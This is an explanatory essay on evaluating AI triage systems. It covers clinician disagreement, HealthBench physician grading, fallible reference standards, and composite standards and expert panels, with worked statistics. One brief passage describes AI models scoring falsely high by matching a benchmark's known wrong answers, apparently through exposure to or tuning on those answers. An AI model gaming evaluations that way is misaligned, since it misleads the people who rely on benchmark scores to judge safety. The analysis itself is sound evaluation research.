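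Occasion noise can be large. In a survey that Dlugos and colleagues review, surgeons judged the same surgical situations twice, and in 12 of the 19 test cases at least a fifth of the answers changed. The triage nurses whom Fernandes and colleagues tested twice were similarly inconsistent.

These categories show where clinicians differ but not why. The clinicians with thresholds of 5% and 10% would produce level noise if they applied those thresholds to every patient, but pattern noise if they differed only about chest pain. In *Clinician Risk Tolerance and Rates of Admission From the Emergency Department*, Smulowitz, Burke and colleagues (2024) found more pattern noise than level noise. They studied 392,676 visits to 691 emergency clinicians in Massachusetts. A quarter of the clinicians admitted 36.3% of their patients or fewer, and another quarter admitted 48% or more. After adjusting for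 the mix of patients, the researchers tested whether clinicians who admitted unusually many patients with one condition also did so with others. The correlations were weak, from 0.09 between genitourinary conditions and syncope (fainting) to 0.48 between cardiac conditions and syncope. Chance variation in each clinician's small number of patients probably lowered them somewhat. Clinicians' scores on a questionnaire about general risk tolerance predicted admissions only slightly, and their scores for fear of malpractice and stress from uncertainty did not predict them. Most disagreement therefore shouldn't be seen as a split between generally cautious and generally relaxed clinicians.

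Missing information usually produces pattern noise too, because clinicians fill the gaps differently. Calling any of this disagreement "noise" assumes that the clinicians ought to agree. That assumption is reasonable if one of them was tired, but less reasonable if they have different, defensible views about acceptable risk.

### How physicians grade replies in HealthBench

The most detailed evidence on the sources of medical disagreement is about grading AI replies rather than triage. It uses data from HealthBench, a benchmark that Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025. *Medmarks* (2026) describes it as a set of health conversations, most of them generated by a language model, with scoring criteria written by 262 physicians from 60 countries. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.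 Each criterion describes something a good reply should contain or avoid, and is worth between −10 and +10 points. An AI grader decides which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum available.

Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 are consensus criteria, which several physicians validated for a whole class of conversations. They cover behaviour such as sending the user to emergency care when necessary, asking for missing details and expressing the right amount of uncertainty. To check the AI grader, physicians also judged whether replies met these criteria. Arora and colleagues reported that physicians agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time, and the AI grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

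That range is probably not simple percent agreement. In the same data, two physicians who judge the same reply by the same criterion agree about 78% of the time. The lower figures look more like macro F1, a measure that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight. For each of the two verdicts, F1 is the number of times both raters chose it, doubled, divided by the number of times either rater chose it, counting both raters' choices. Macro F1 is the average of the two. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so with 78% agreement:

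F1 for "met" = (2 × 0.66) / (0.77 + 0.77) = 0.86

F1 for "not met" = (2 × 0.12) / (0.23 + 0.23) = 0.52

Macro F1 = (0.86 + 0.52) / 2 = 0.69

*MeditronFO* (2026) reports a value of 0.672 for physicians scored against their colleagues. The corresponding kappa is only about 0.38, because most grades are "met".

Physicians judging AI answers in other tests agree at broadly similar rates. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians agreed 84.1% of the time on whether an answer was correct (kappa 0.61). In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan. Pairs of physicians in that study agreed on 75.6% of criteria (kappa 0.51).

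*RubricsTree* (2026) calls the consensus criteria "deterministic, unambiguous, and agreed upon across raters". This confuses agreement that the behaviours matter, which the physicians had reached, with agreement about whether a given reply showed them. Physicians often disagreed about the replies, and on the criteria about emergency referrals they split on 25.8% of cases.

### What explains the physicians' disagreement?

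Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed all 60,896 of these judgments, which 186 physicians made on 29,511 cases. A case here is a combination of one conversation, one reply and one criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. To find out where the variation lay, the researchers fitted a model in which each grade (1 for met, 0 for not met) is the sum of an overall average, an adjustment for the physician, an adjustment for the criterion and a remainder:

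| Source | Share of the variance in grades |
|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 81.8% |

The 2.4% is level noise, which means that some physicians are slightly more lenient than others. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate changed by only 0.06 percentage points. The 15.8% means that replies meet some criteria more often than others, which can happen without any disagreement. When the researchers modelled disagreement itself, the criterion explained only 3.6 to 6.9% of it.

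They interpret the 81.8% as pattern noise plus occasion noise. This overstates the noise, because the model has no term for the quality of the reply. If every physician passes a good reply and fails a bad one, the difference still counts towards the remainder. The rate at which pairs of physicians disagree gives a better estimate. For yes-or-no grades, the variance within a case is half that rate, or 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18, so about 61% of the variance comes from physicians disagreeing about the same case. Of the 81.8%, about 23 percentage points are probably real differences between cases that have nothing to do with the criterion. Pattern and occasion noise are still much larger than level noise after this correction.

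Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which cases would split the physicians, mostly without success. Disagreement was somewhat more common in emergency medicine (24.1%) than in family medicine (20.8%), but no two specialties differed reliably once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. Physicians disagreed slightly more on criteria that call for a value judgment than on criteria that call for a check of facts. The length of the reply made no clear difference. A model that used numerical representations of the full text predicted disagreement no better than chance.

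Physicians agreed more about clearly good or clearly bad replies than about borderline ones. This finding is partly circular because the researchers measured quality with the same grades, but a weaker effect remained when they left the case in question out of that measure. Similarly, two groups of physicians in Zheng and colleagues' Chinese benchmark often disagreed about replies that were broadly plausible but only implied when the patient should seek emergency care or how to follow up. Information can therefore be missing from the reply as well as from the patient's story.

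The clearest clue came from a separate set of labels. For 711 conversations, physicians had earlier agreed on whether the user's message involved reducible uncertainty, such as missing context or ambiguous phrasing, or only irreducible uncertainty, meaning real medical ambiguity. These conversations accounted for 8,526 cases:

| Physicians' label for the conversation | Cases | Cases that split the graders |
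|---|---|---|
| Some information missing or unclear | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Only medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |

Missing or unclear information raised the odds of disagreement 2.55 times, while medical ambiguity alone made almost no difference. A second set of labels gave a similar result, with graders disagreeing on 35.3% of cases that lacked enough context and 25.8% of those that had enough. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that better-specified scenarios could remove some of the disagreement, but they expect most of it to remain.

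### Does medical ambiguity matter?

The evidence falls well short of supporting a face-value reading of the table for triage. That reading suggests that physicians can still agree about cases medicine cannot resolve, and that a designer who fills in the missing details can mostly ignore real ambiguity.

94% of the cases had exactly two graders, which is too few to show how divided physicians are. If a share p of all physicians would mark a criterion as met, two randomly chosen physicians disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Even when opinion is evenly divided, they agree half the time. A disagreement rate of 13.4% could mean that about 7% of physicians dissent on every case, or that physicians are evenly divided on 27% of cases and unanimous on the rest. The published data could not distinguish between these two situations.

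No physician graded the same case twice, so stable differences of opinion cannot be told apart from momentary lapses. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-reading biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. They suggest that occasion noise, the variation in one person's judgments of the same case, might make up 20 to 40% of the remainder in HealthBench, but this is a guess based on a different task.

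Together, the labels account for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, partly because each label describes a whole conversation, while physicians disagree about a particular reply and criterion. The comparison also does not adjust for the criterion. If physicians judged conversations with missing information by vaguer criteria, the criteria would explain some of the difference between 28.0% and 13.4%.

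It is also unclear what the physicians who assigned the labels counted as ambiguity. *ClinAlign* (2026), which has a similar classification, defines uncertainty as irreducible if nobody can resolve it remotely and the patient needs an examination or a test. By that definition, not knowing the asthma patient's carbon dioxide level is irreducible uncertainty for a chatbot, but an ordinary missing result for a hospital nurse. If HealthBench's physicians used the same definition, the "only medical ambiguity" group includes many cases of missing information.

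The biggest problem is that grading a reply is a different task from choosing an urgency level. Suppose a chatbot explains the uncertainty to the patient with an 8% chance of an emergency and lists the symptoms that should send them to hospital. Both clinicians could agree that the reply expresses the right amount of uncertainty and handles the risk well, although one would refer the patient now and the other would not. They can agree on a criterion about hedging without settling the threshold for referral, but a triage scale would make each of them choose how urgent the case is.

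The labelled cases may not include the emergency referrals. Graders disagreed on 19.2% of the 8,526 cases, the same rate as for HealthBench's group of criteria on hedging and well below the 25.8% for emergency referrals. This evidence is only circumstantial, but it suggests that the comparison tested ambiguity on questions about tone and confidence rather than urgency. So the finding about missing information is worth acting on, but we can't infer much about triage from the finding about ambiguity.

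### What each source asks of a test designer

When clinicians disagree about a vignette, the designer should first look for mistakes, including mistakes in the benchmark. Hisada and colleagues traced over a third of the problems they corrected to HealthBench's original criteria. One set of criteria both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping the same medication. Other criteria were right in one country but wrong in another. For a conversation about acute chest pain, a direct translation of the criteria required the reply to give Brazilian emergency numbers. None of 54 replies met that criterion, but 48 did after physicians changed the number to Japan's 119.

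Some disagreements about a criterion are mistakes, and others are reasonable differences in judgment. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) contrasts two questions about an AI-written clinical note. Whether the note kept an instruction to seek emergency care has a definite answer, so graders who disagree should work out who is wrong. But clinicians can reasonably differ on whether the note is complete enough, and that disagreement is worth keeping. The type of disagreement can be recorded at adjudication, the step that turns differing answers into one. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist did this for questions about cancer patients' records, using separate categories for answers that meant the same thing, errors too small to affect a clinical decision, and conflicts that would change the patient's care.

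More specific criteria may prevent some mistakes. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that weaker and stronger AI graders performed more alike when the criteria named particular facts to check. Physicians may not benefit as much, since the wording of criteria explained little of the disagreement in HealthBench.

If a vignette leaves out a fact that would settle the disagreement, the designer can add it and ask the clinicians again. If they then agree, the cause was missing information. But the omission may be deliberate, because real users often leave out important details. *ClinAlign* calls a case "conditionally emergent" when the missing details determine whether it is urgent, and says that a reply should ask about them and explain which warning signs call for immediate care. A test that accepts only a single urgency level cannot give credit for such a reply, so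 the designer should either supply the fact or allow the AI to ask for it.

Giving clinicians some of the same vignettes again after a few weeks would show how often they contradict themselves, which is a measure of occasion noise. Using more raters also helps, because if physicians are evenly divided about a case, two of them will agree by chance half the time, but five will be unanimous only about 6% of the time.

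To detect different thresholds, the designer can ask clinicians to choose a level and also to estimate how likely an emergency is and how likely it would have to be before they sent the patient to hospital. If one clinician puts the chance of an emergency at 2% and another at 15%, they should compare their reasons, because one may have noticed something that the other missed. If both put it at 8% and still choose different levels, more facts about the patient are unlikely to make them agree, and adjudication would only replace one defensible threshold with another.

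## What does a fallible set of answers do to an AI's score?

Suppose that every vignette in a benchmark really is either an emergency or not, and that the clinicians who set the reference standard are sometimes wrong. The AI then loses points when it correctly disagrees with them, which can make a good AI look dangerous. It also gains points when it repeats their mistakes, so a mediocre AI can look perfect.

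### A good AI scored against imperfect clinicians

Suppose 400 of 2,000 vignettes are true emergencies, a prevalence of 20%. The clinicians' answers have a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. The AI scores 95% on both, so it is better at catching emergencies and equally good at avoiding false alarms. These figures are invented but plausible. Two clinicians with the error rates above, erring independently, would agree on 87% of cases with a kappa of 0.62, close to the telephone triage nurses' average of 0.61 against experts.

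Assume conditional independence for now, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, the clinicians' errors say nothing about the AI's. The AI then flags 95% of the emergencies that the clinicians caught and 95% of those they missed:

| True answer | Clinicians' answer | Cases | AI flags | AI does not flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Emergency | 340 | 323 | 17 |
| Emergency | Not an emergency | 60 | 57 | 3 |
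| Not an emergency | Emergency | 80 | 4 | 76 |
| Not an emergency | Not an emergency | 1,520 | 76 | 1,444 |

Someone who has only the clinicians' answers cannot see the first column. By those answers, the AI flagged 327 of 420 emergencies and did not flag 1,447 of 1,580 non-emergencies, so its apparent sensitivity is 78% and its apparent specificity is 92%.

Scored against the clinicians' answers, the AI appears to have under-triaged 93 patients and over-triaged 133. But in 76 of the 93 cases the AI was right and the clinicians had raised a false alarm, so only 17 were real emergencies. Of the 133, 57 were emergencies that the clinicians had missed. Even a perfect AI would have a sensitivity of only 81% when scored against these answers.

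Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, give the general formulas. Let p be the prevalence, Se and Sp the AI's true sensitivity and specificity, and Se′ and Sp′ the clinicians'. The clinicians flag a share F of all cases:

F = p·Se′ + (1 − p)(1 − Sp′) = 0.17 + 0.04 = 0.21

Apparent sensitivity is the share of all cases that both the AI and the clinicians flag, divided by F:

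Apparent sensitivity = [p·Se·Se′ + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)(1 − Sp′)] / F = (0.1615 + 0.002) / 0.21 = 0.78

The first term in the brackets covers true emergencies that both flag, and the second covers false alarms that both happen to raise. Apparent specificity works the same way for the cases that neither flags:

Apparent specificity = [p(1 − Se)(1 − Se′) + (1 − p)·Sp·Sp′] / (1 − F) = (0.0015 + 0.722) / 0.79 = 0.92

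Here the first term covers emergencies that both miss, and the second covers non-emergencies that both leave alone. Rearranging the formulas shows where the lost points go:

Apparent sensitivity = Se − [(1 − p)(1 − Sp′) / F] × (Se + Sp − 1)

Apparent specificity = Sp − [p(1 − Se′) / (1 − F)] × (Se + Sp − 1)

The fraction in the first line is the share of the clinicians' "emergencies" that are false alarms, here 80 of 420, or 19%. In the second line it is the share of their "non-emergencies" that are missed emergencies, here 60 of 1,580, or 4%. The last factor, Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one. Any AI that does better than guessing has a positive index, so with independent errors a fallible reference standard can only lower its scores. It also lowers a good AI's scores more than a bad one's, which narrows the gap between them.

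The clinicians' false alarms cause most of the drop in the AI's apparent sensitivity. If the clinicians caught every emergency but raised the same false alarms, the AI's apparent sensitivity would rise only from 78% to 80%. If they raised no false alarms, it would equal the true value of 95%, however many emergencies they missed. Clinicians who send doubtful cases to hospital to be safe can therefore make an accurate AI look unsafe.

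### The same AI at a different prevalence

True sensitivity and specificity need not depend on how common emergencies are, but the apparent versions do. The table keeps all the true error rates the same and changes only the prevalence:

| Prevalence | Clinicians' "emergencies" that are false alarms | AI's apparent sensitivity | AI's apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 53% | 48% | 94% |
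| 20% | 19% | 78% | 92% |
| 50% | 6% | 90% | 83% |

When emergencies are rare, even careful clinicians flag more false alarms than real emergencies, and the AI seems to miss half of the emergencies. A benchmark where emergencies are as rare as in ordinary life will therefore make the AI look worse at catching them than a benchmark where half the cases are emergencies. In practice the error rates would probably change too, since a set with more emergencies may also have more obvious ones.

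Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations on Evaluation*, simulated the effect of errors in labels that a language model extracts from radiology reports. At a prevalence of 10%, labels with perfect sensitivity and 90% specificity made a flawless AI appear to catch only 53% of cases. (The abstract gives the labels' specificity as 95%, but that would produce 69%.) At a prevalence of 90%, labels that missed 10% of true cases instead reduced the flawless AI's apparent specificity to 53%.

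### When the AI makes the same mistakes as the clinicians

Independence is a strong assumption. If some cases are misleading, they may mislead both the clinicians and the AI. Subtil and colleagues allow for this with two covariances, one for true emergencies (ξ) and one for non-emergencies (ε). Each is the share of such cases that both raters flag, minus the share that both would flag if their errors were independent. Both apparent scores then change:

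Change in apparent sensitivity = [p·ξ + (1 − p)·ε] / F

Change in apparent specificity = [p·ξ + (1 − p)·ε] / (1 − F)

Suppose the AI flags every case the clinicians flag, including their false alarms, and also 40 of the 60 emergencies they missed. It still catches 380 of the 400 emergencies and raises 80 false alarms, so its true sensitivity and specificity remain 95%. The AI and the clinicians now agree in flagging 85% of emergencies instead of 80.75%, so ξ is 0.0425. They agree in flagging 5% of non-emergencies instead of 0.25%, so ε is 0.0475. The AI's apparent sensitivity rises by (0.0085 + 0.038) / 0.21, or 22 percentage points, from 78% to 100%, and most of that gain comes from the shared false alarms.

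| AI | True sensitivity | True specificity | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 100% | 100% | 81% | 96% |
| Errs independently of the clinicians | 95% | 95% | 78% | 92% |
| Copies every clinician alarm | 95% | 95% | 100% | 97% |
| Copies every clinician answer | 85% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Ranking the AIs by their apparent scores gives badly wrong results. The AI that copies every answer gets full marks despite missing 60 emergencies, while the one that makes no errors appears to miss a fifth of emergencies.

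An AI that repeated half of the clinicians' false alarms and otherwise erred independently would have an apparent sensitivity of 86%. If it never erred on the same case as the clinicians, the figure would be 76%, the lowest possible. An AI with a true sensitivity of 95% could therefore score anywhere from 76% to 100%, and it would score near the bottom of that range if its errors were independent of the clinicians'. The range is wider when emergencies are rarer. It spanned 37 percentage points in one of Chavoshi and colleagues' simulations, which had a prevalence of 10% and labels somewhat better than the clinicians' answers here.

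Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, worked out when agreement with human answers is a safe underestimate of true accuracy. On the cases that the humans get wrong, the AI must be more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. For a yes-or-no question, this means being right on more than half of the humans' mistakes. The independent AI is right on 133 of the 140 cases that the clinicians in the example get wrong, so its 89% agreement with them understates its true accuracy of 95%. The AI that copies every alarm is right on only 40 of those cases, so its 98% agreement overstates its accuracy. The condition is hard to check in practice because nobody knows which of the reference answers are wrong.

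### Do real AI systems share their graders' errors?

Researchers can measure shared errors when they have better answers to compare with. Huh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Expert-Determined Reference Standards in Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance*, used 50 chest X-rays from patients with pathologist-confirmed lung cancer and 50 from people with normal CT scans. They scored a commercial AI against the pathology and CT results, and then against the majority vote of seven chest radiologists, who missed about a third of the cancers but raised no false alarms. They scored ten other radiologists, working without the AI, in the same two ways.

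| | Scored against pathology and CT | Scored against the radiologists' majority |
|---|---|---|
| AI's sensitivity | 82.6% | 94.6% |
| AI's specificity | 100% | 85.5% |
| AI's accuracy | 91.0% | 88.6% |
| Other radiologists' accuracy | 80.3% | 86.5% |

Since the majority raised no false alarms, the AI's measured sensitivity would have stayed at 82.6% if its errors had been independent of the majority's. The extra 12 points arose because the AI tended to miss the same cancers as the majority. It found 95% of the cancers the majority had found but only a little over half of those the majority had missed. The AI never flagged a healthy person, so all of its apparent false alarms were real cancers. Scoring against the majority vote also cut the AI's lead over the other radiologists from 11 points to 2, partly because those radiologists tended to miss the same cancers as the majority.

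Huh and colleagues suggest that the AI has this blind spot because it was trained on X-rays in which experts had found visible cancers. That may be part of the reason, but eight of the 50 cancers were not visible on the X-ray at all, so the AI and the radiologists could have missed the same ones without either learning from the other. Subtil and colleagues similarly argue that medical tests in general can err on the same patients because they all detect severe cases more easily than mild ones. In triage, a clinician and a chatbot might both miss a heart attack without chest pain.

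A language model that has learned medicine from clinicians' writing could also pick up their habits, such as sending everyone with a certain complaint to hospital. The X-ray study can't show how often this happens in triage. There is more direct evidence that training on wrong answers can harm a model. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited MedCalc-Bench, which asks models to calculate medical risk scores from patient notes. GPT-4 had extracted the patient details used to calculate the benchmark's answers. At least 27% of the 1,047 test answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate.

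Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding one for matching the original answers and the other for matching recalculated ones. They tested both on 50 disputed cases that physicians had worked out themselves. The model scored 28% on these cases before training. The copy trained on the original answers scored 38%, and the copy trained on the recalculated answers scored 52%.

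Leading models from early 2026 also scored 16 to 23 points lower against the original answers than against the recalculated ones. But most of the recalculated answers came from another AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they matched the physicians on only 74% of the 50 disputed cases. If the tested models share some of Gemini's mistakes, their new scores are too high, for the same reason as the copying AI's score above.

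An AI that agrees unusually often with a benchmark's known mistakes may have seen the benchmark's answers, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. Outside medicine, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined reward models, which score other models' answers during training. One reward model agreed with 78% of the labels that the audit had identified as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers.

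### A ceiling that does not need a true answer

The formulas for apparent sensitivity and specificity, the covariances, and Xu and colleagues' condition all assume that each case has a true answer. That assumption is reasonable for lung cancer, but less so for the patient with an 8% chance of an emergency, because clinicians with different thresholds would treat that patient differently. Disagreement limits scores in such cases too, but showing this requires an argument that doesn't assume a true answer.

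*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts the majority answer as correct. If 60% of experts give that answer to each question, another expert from the same group has an independent 60% chance of matching it each time. That expert's chance of scoring 80% or more on 100 such questions is about 1 in 60,000. If 90% of experts give the majority answer, the chance is over 99%. An expert can therefore expect a high score only on questions that experts largely agree about. Luck matters more when there are few questions, and on ten questions with 60% agreement an expert would score 80% or more about one time in six.

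They tested this on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled independently. They took the majority label as correct, scored three other radiologists and several AI models against it, and grouped the X-rays by how many of the five had agreed. The results below are for spotting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

| Radiologists who gave the majority label | X-rays | Other radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
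|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |

The models looked nearly as good as the other radiologists when the five were split, but were 26 points behind when the five were unanimous. So a benchmark full of contested cases could hide a large difference in skill. The paper's other striking example, enlarged hearts, is weaker. Gemini 3 and the radiologists had almost the same F1 overall (0.66 and 0.68) but very different F1 on the unanimous X-rays (0.35 and 0.70). But only about six of those 162 X-rays showed an enlarged heart, and accuracy across all 162 was 91% for Gemini 3 and 98% for the radiologists.

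An AI can exceed this ceiling, although Elangovan and colleagues apply it to any classifier, human or machine. The coin represents someone who answers like a randomly chosen expert, whereas an AI can always give the most popular answer. Suppose that 60% of all clinicians would send each of a set of patients to hospital, and that the reference standard is the majority vote of five of them. The vote will be "hospital" 68% of the time, so an AI that always says "hospital" scores 68%, while an individual clinician averages only 54%. The AI scores higher because it gives the answer most clinicians would give, which may not be the best one for the patient. Its ceiling is 68%, because nothing in the vignettes reveals which five clinicians voted.

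An AI's score could also change if a different group of clinicians wrote the answers. Suppose a second group agrees with the first on 87% of cases, and an AI matches the first group on 89%. The AI's agreement with the second group could be from 76% to 98%, depending on how many of the same cases the AI and the second group answer differently from the first. If the groups agreed on 97% of cases, the range would shrink to between 86% and 92%. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and Shetty, 2021) compares ways of labelling 1,100 chest X-rays and treats reproducibility of the answers as a goal in itself.

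Chen, Mermel and Liu (2021), in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, define "reference standard" more strictly than most triage studies do, as a widely accepted gold standard or, failing that, a substitute that correlates closely with patient outcomes. They argue that researchers who have neither should stop claiming "accuracy", "sensitivity" or "specificity" and report only the AI's agreement with whatever they compared it with. By that rule, the 78% in the worked example is the share of the clinicians' alarms that the AI also raised, not the AI's sensitivity.

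## Does combining several clinicians give a better reference standard?

Asking more clinicians about each vignette can make the reference standard much better or somewhat worse, depending on how the test designer combines their answers. In the previous section's example, a clinician with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% gets 140 of 2,000 vignettes wrong. A majority vote of three such clinicians gets about 36 wrong. But if the designer asks two of them and counts a case as an emergency whenever either one does, 165 answers are wrong.

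### Three rules for combining answers

A composite reference standard combines several fallible judgments or tests under a fixed rule. Alonzo and Pepe (1998), in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*, proposed it for infections such as chlamydia. The usual reference test, growing the bacteria in a cell culture, almost never gives a positive result for an uninfected person but misses some infections. Alonzo and Pepe therefore counted a patient as infected if either the culture or a second reference test was positive. The rule does not use the result of the new test being evaluated.

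A benchmark designer can treat clinicians' answers in the same way. The table below applies three rules to clinicians with the error rates above, assuming that their errors are independent and that 400 of the 2,000 vignettes are emergencies. Under the "either" rule, the standard misses an emergency only if both clinicians miss it, so its sensitivity is 1 − 0.15², or 98%. It classifies a non-emergency correctly only if both clinicians do, so its specificity is 0.95², or 90%. The "both" rule flags an emergency only if both clinicians do, which lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. A majority of three catches an emergency if all three clinicians flag it or exactly two do, so its sensitivity is 0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15, or 94%. The AI is the one from the previous section, with a true sensitivity and specificity of 95% and errors independent of the clinicians'.

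| Who has to say "emergency" | Standard's sensitivity | Standard's specificity | Wrong answers | AI's apparent sensitivity | AI's apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clinician | 85% | 95% | 140 | 78% | 92% |
| Either of two | 98% | 90% | 165 | 69% | 94% |
| Both of two | 72% | 99.8% | 115 | 94% | 89% |
| Majority of three | 94% | 99% | 36 | 92% | 94% |

The "either" rule makes the AI look most dangerous, even though it misses only 9 of the 400 emergencies and so seems the cautious choice for a safety test. Two clinicians raise more false alarms than one, and 156 of the 547 cases that the rule counts as emergencies are not emergencies. The AI correctly judges 148 of these to be non-emergencies, but each one is scored as under-triage. Only about 20 of the 168 patients whom the AI seems to under-triage have an emergency.

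The "both" rule produces four false alarms, so the AI's apparent sensitivity is close to its true value. But the standard misses 111 emergencies. The AI catches 105 of them, and these make up more than half of its apparent over-triage. The 94% sensitivity also covers only emergencies clear enough for both clinicians to spot, so it would be too high for an AI that struggled with the less obvious ones.

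The "either" rule suits chlamydia tests because they rarely give false alarms. Clinicians who send doubtful cases to hospital give false alarms more often, so an evaluation that borrows the rule from infectious disease research will probably score a good AI too low.

### The case for a fixed rule, and the case against

A composite standard applies the same rule to every case, so anyone with the raw answers can reproduce the result. Naaktgeboren, Bertens and colleagues (2013), in *Value of composite reference standards in diagnostic research*, consider this reproducibility the main advantage of a composite standard. They admit that choosing the rule is subjective, and they advise researchers to fix it before the study, report how many cases received each combination of results, and test other rules if the best one is unclear. They also warn against scoring a new test against each reference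 test separately and averaging the scores. In the example, that average would stay at 78% however many clinicians took part.

Critics object that adding information can make a composite standard worse. *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues, 2015) shows that when a single positive test is enough to count a case as positive, adding tests raises the standard's sensitivity but lowers its specificity, unless every test has perfect specificity. With three clinicians, any of whom can declare an emergency, the AI's apparent sensitivity falls to 62%, and with five it falls to 52%. If all five had to agree, the standard would miss 56% of emergencies.

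A majority vote avoids this problem in the example, where the AI's apparent sensitivity rises to 95% with five clinicians. But voting helps only on cases that each clinician is more likely than not to get right. If each has a 40% chance of recognizing an unusual emergency, a majority of three recognizes it 35% of the time. Such cases may not be rare. The nurses Mistry and colleagues tested matched the published level on only 44% of high-acuity scenarios, although they had five levels to choose from.

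Dendukuri and colleagues (2018), in *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research*, add that results based on composite standards change with prevalence, so they may not be comparable across studies. The rules differ greatly in how much this matters. The table shows the apparent sensitivity of the same AI:

| Prevalence | One clinician | Either of two | Both of two | Majority of three |
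|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48% | 36% | 89% | 83% |
| 20% | 78% | 69% | 94% | 92% |
| 50% | 90% | 87% | 95% | 94% |

Their other complaint is that a composite standard puts each case into one of two groups and then ignores any doubt about it. How much doubt there is can be worked out for the majority of three at 20% prevalence:

| Clinicians who say "emergency" | Cases | True emergencies | Share that are emergencies |
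|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 246 | 246 | over 99% |
| 2 | 141 | 130 | 92% |
| 1 | 240 | 23 | 10% |
| 0 | 1,373 | 1 | 0.1% |

A majority rule treats the 240 cases with one vote the same as the 1,373 with none. Yet a patient with one vote has a 10% chance of an emergency. Most emergency physicians want to miss fewer than 1% of acute coronary syndromes, so they would hesitate to keep such a patient at home. An AI that sends all 240 to hospital is marked as over-triaging every one, though many clinicians would defend its advice. The designer can preserve some of the lost information by publishing the votes along with the final answers.

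### Errors that a vote can't remove

All these figures assume that the clinicians err independently. Naaktgeboren and colleagues point out that using several tests helps only if some are right where others are wrong. Suppose instead that 40 of the 400 emergencies look harmless to every clinician, and that each clinician still catches 340 overall. A majority of three then catches 357 emergencies rather than 376, and adding more clinicians cannot raise the total above 360. Something like this happened in Huh and colleagues' X-ray study, where the majority of seven radiologists still missed about a third of the lung cancers.

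An AI that misses the same 40 emergencies, catches all the others and has a specificity of 95% has a true sensitivity of 90%. But it scores 97% against the majority vote of three clinicians.

A vote among clinicians gives some protection against unfairly favoring an AI that has picked up one clinician's habits. The AI in the previous section copied every alarm one clinician raised. Suppose two more clinicians, who err independently, vote alongside that clinician. The copying AI's apparent sensitivity drops from 100% to 95%, while the equally accurate independent AI's rises from 78% to 92%, so most of the unfair advantage disappears. An AI that had learned a habit most clinicians share would keep its advantage.

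### Expert panels and adjudication

Composite rules work best with simple answers. When the evidence for a case is varied, researchers often ask a panel of experts to weigh it and settle on an answer. Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Symptom checkers* that tools for home use need such a panel because they have to deal with so many conditions.

Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, reviewed 81 studies that used panels. Among the 63 that gave the panel's size, two members was the most common number and nine was the maximum. A more recent review, *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*, covers 318 studies published between 2012 and 2022, of which 31% evaluated software, including AI. The typical panel had three members, and the review distinguishes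 four ways of reaching an answer:

| Procedure | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Experts judge separately, and a fixed rule combines their answers | 33% |
| Experts discuss every case | 27% |
| Experts judge separately, then discuss the cases on which they differ | 11% |
| Experts judge separately, and another expert decides the cases on which they differ | 8% |
| Unclear or not reported | 21% |

The first of these is a composite reference standard built from clinicians' answers, provided that it keeps every case. The fourth, the tiebreaker, gives the same result as a majority vote of three with less reading, if the third clinician judges independently. In the example, two clinicians would differ on 254 of the 2,000 vignettes, so the third would have to read only those. The easiest way to ensure independence is to hide the first two answers from the third clinician.

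Discussion can correct oversights that would otherwise be counted in a vote. But Bertens and colleagues warn that panel members influence each other for better or worse, and they found no good evidence on whether discussion or separate judgment produces better answers. In the worst case, two clinicians always defer to a senior colleague who has the same error rates as they do. The panel of three then gets 140 answers wrong instead of 36, and the AI's apparent sensitivity falls from 92% to 78%, yet the published answers would look unanimous. When members disagree only about how much risk is acceptable, the panel may adopt the threshold of its most persuasive member.

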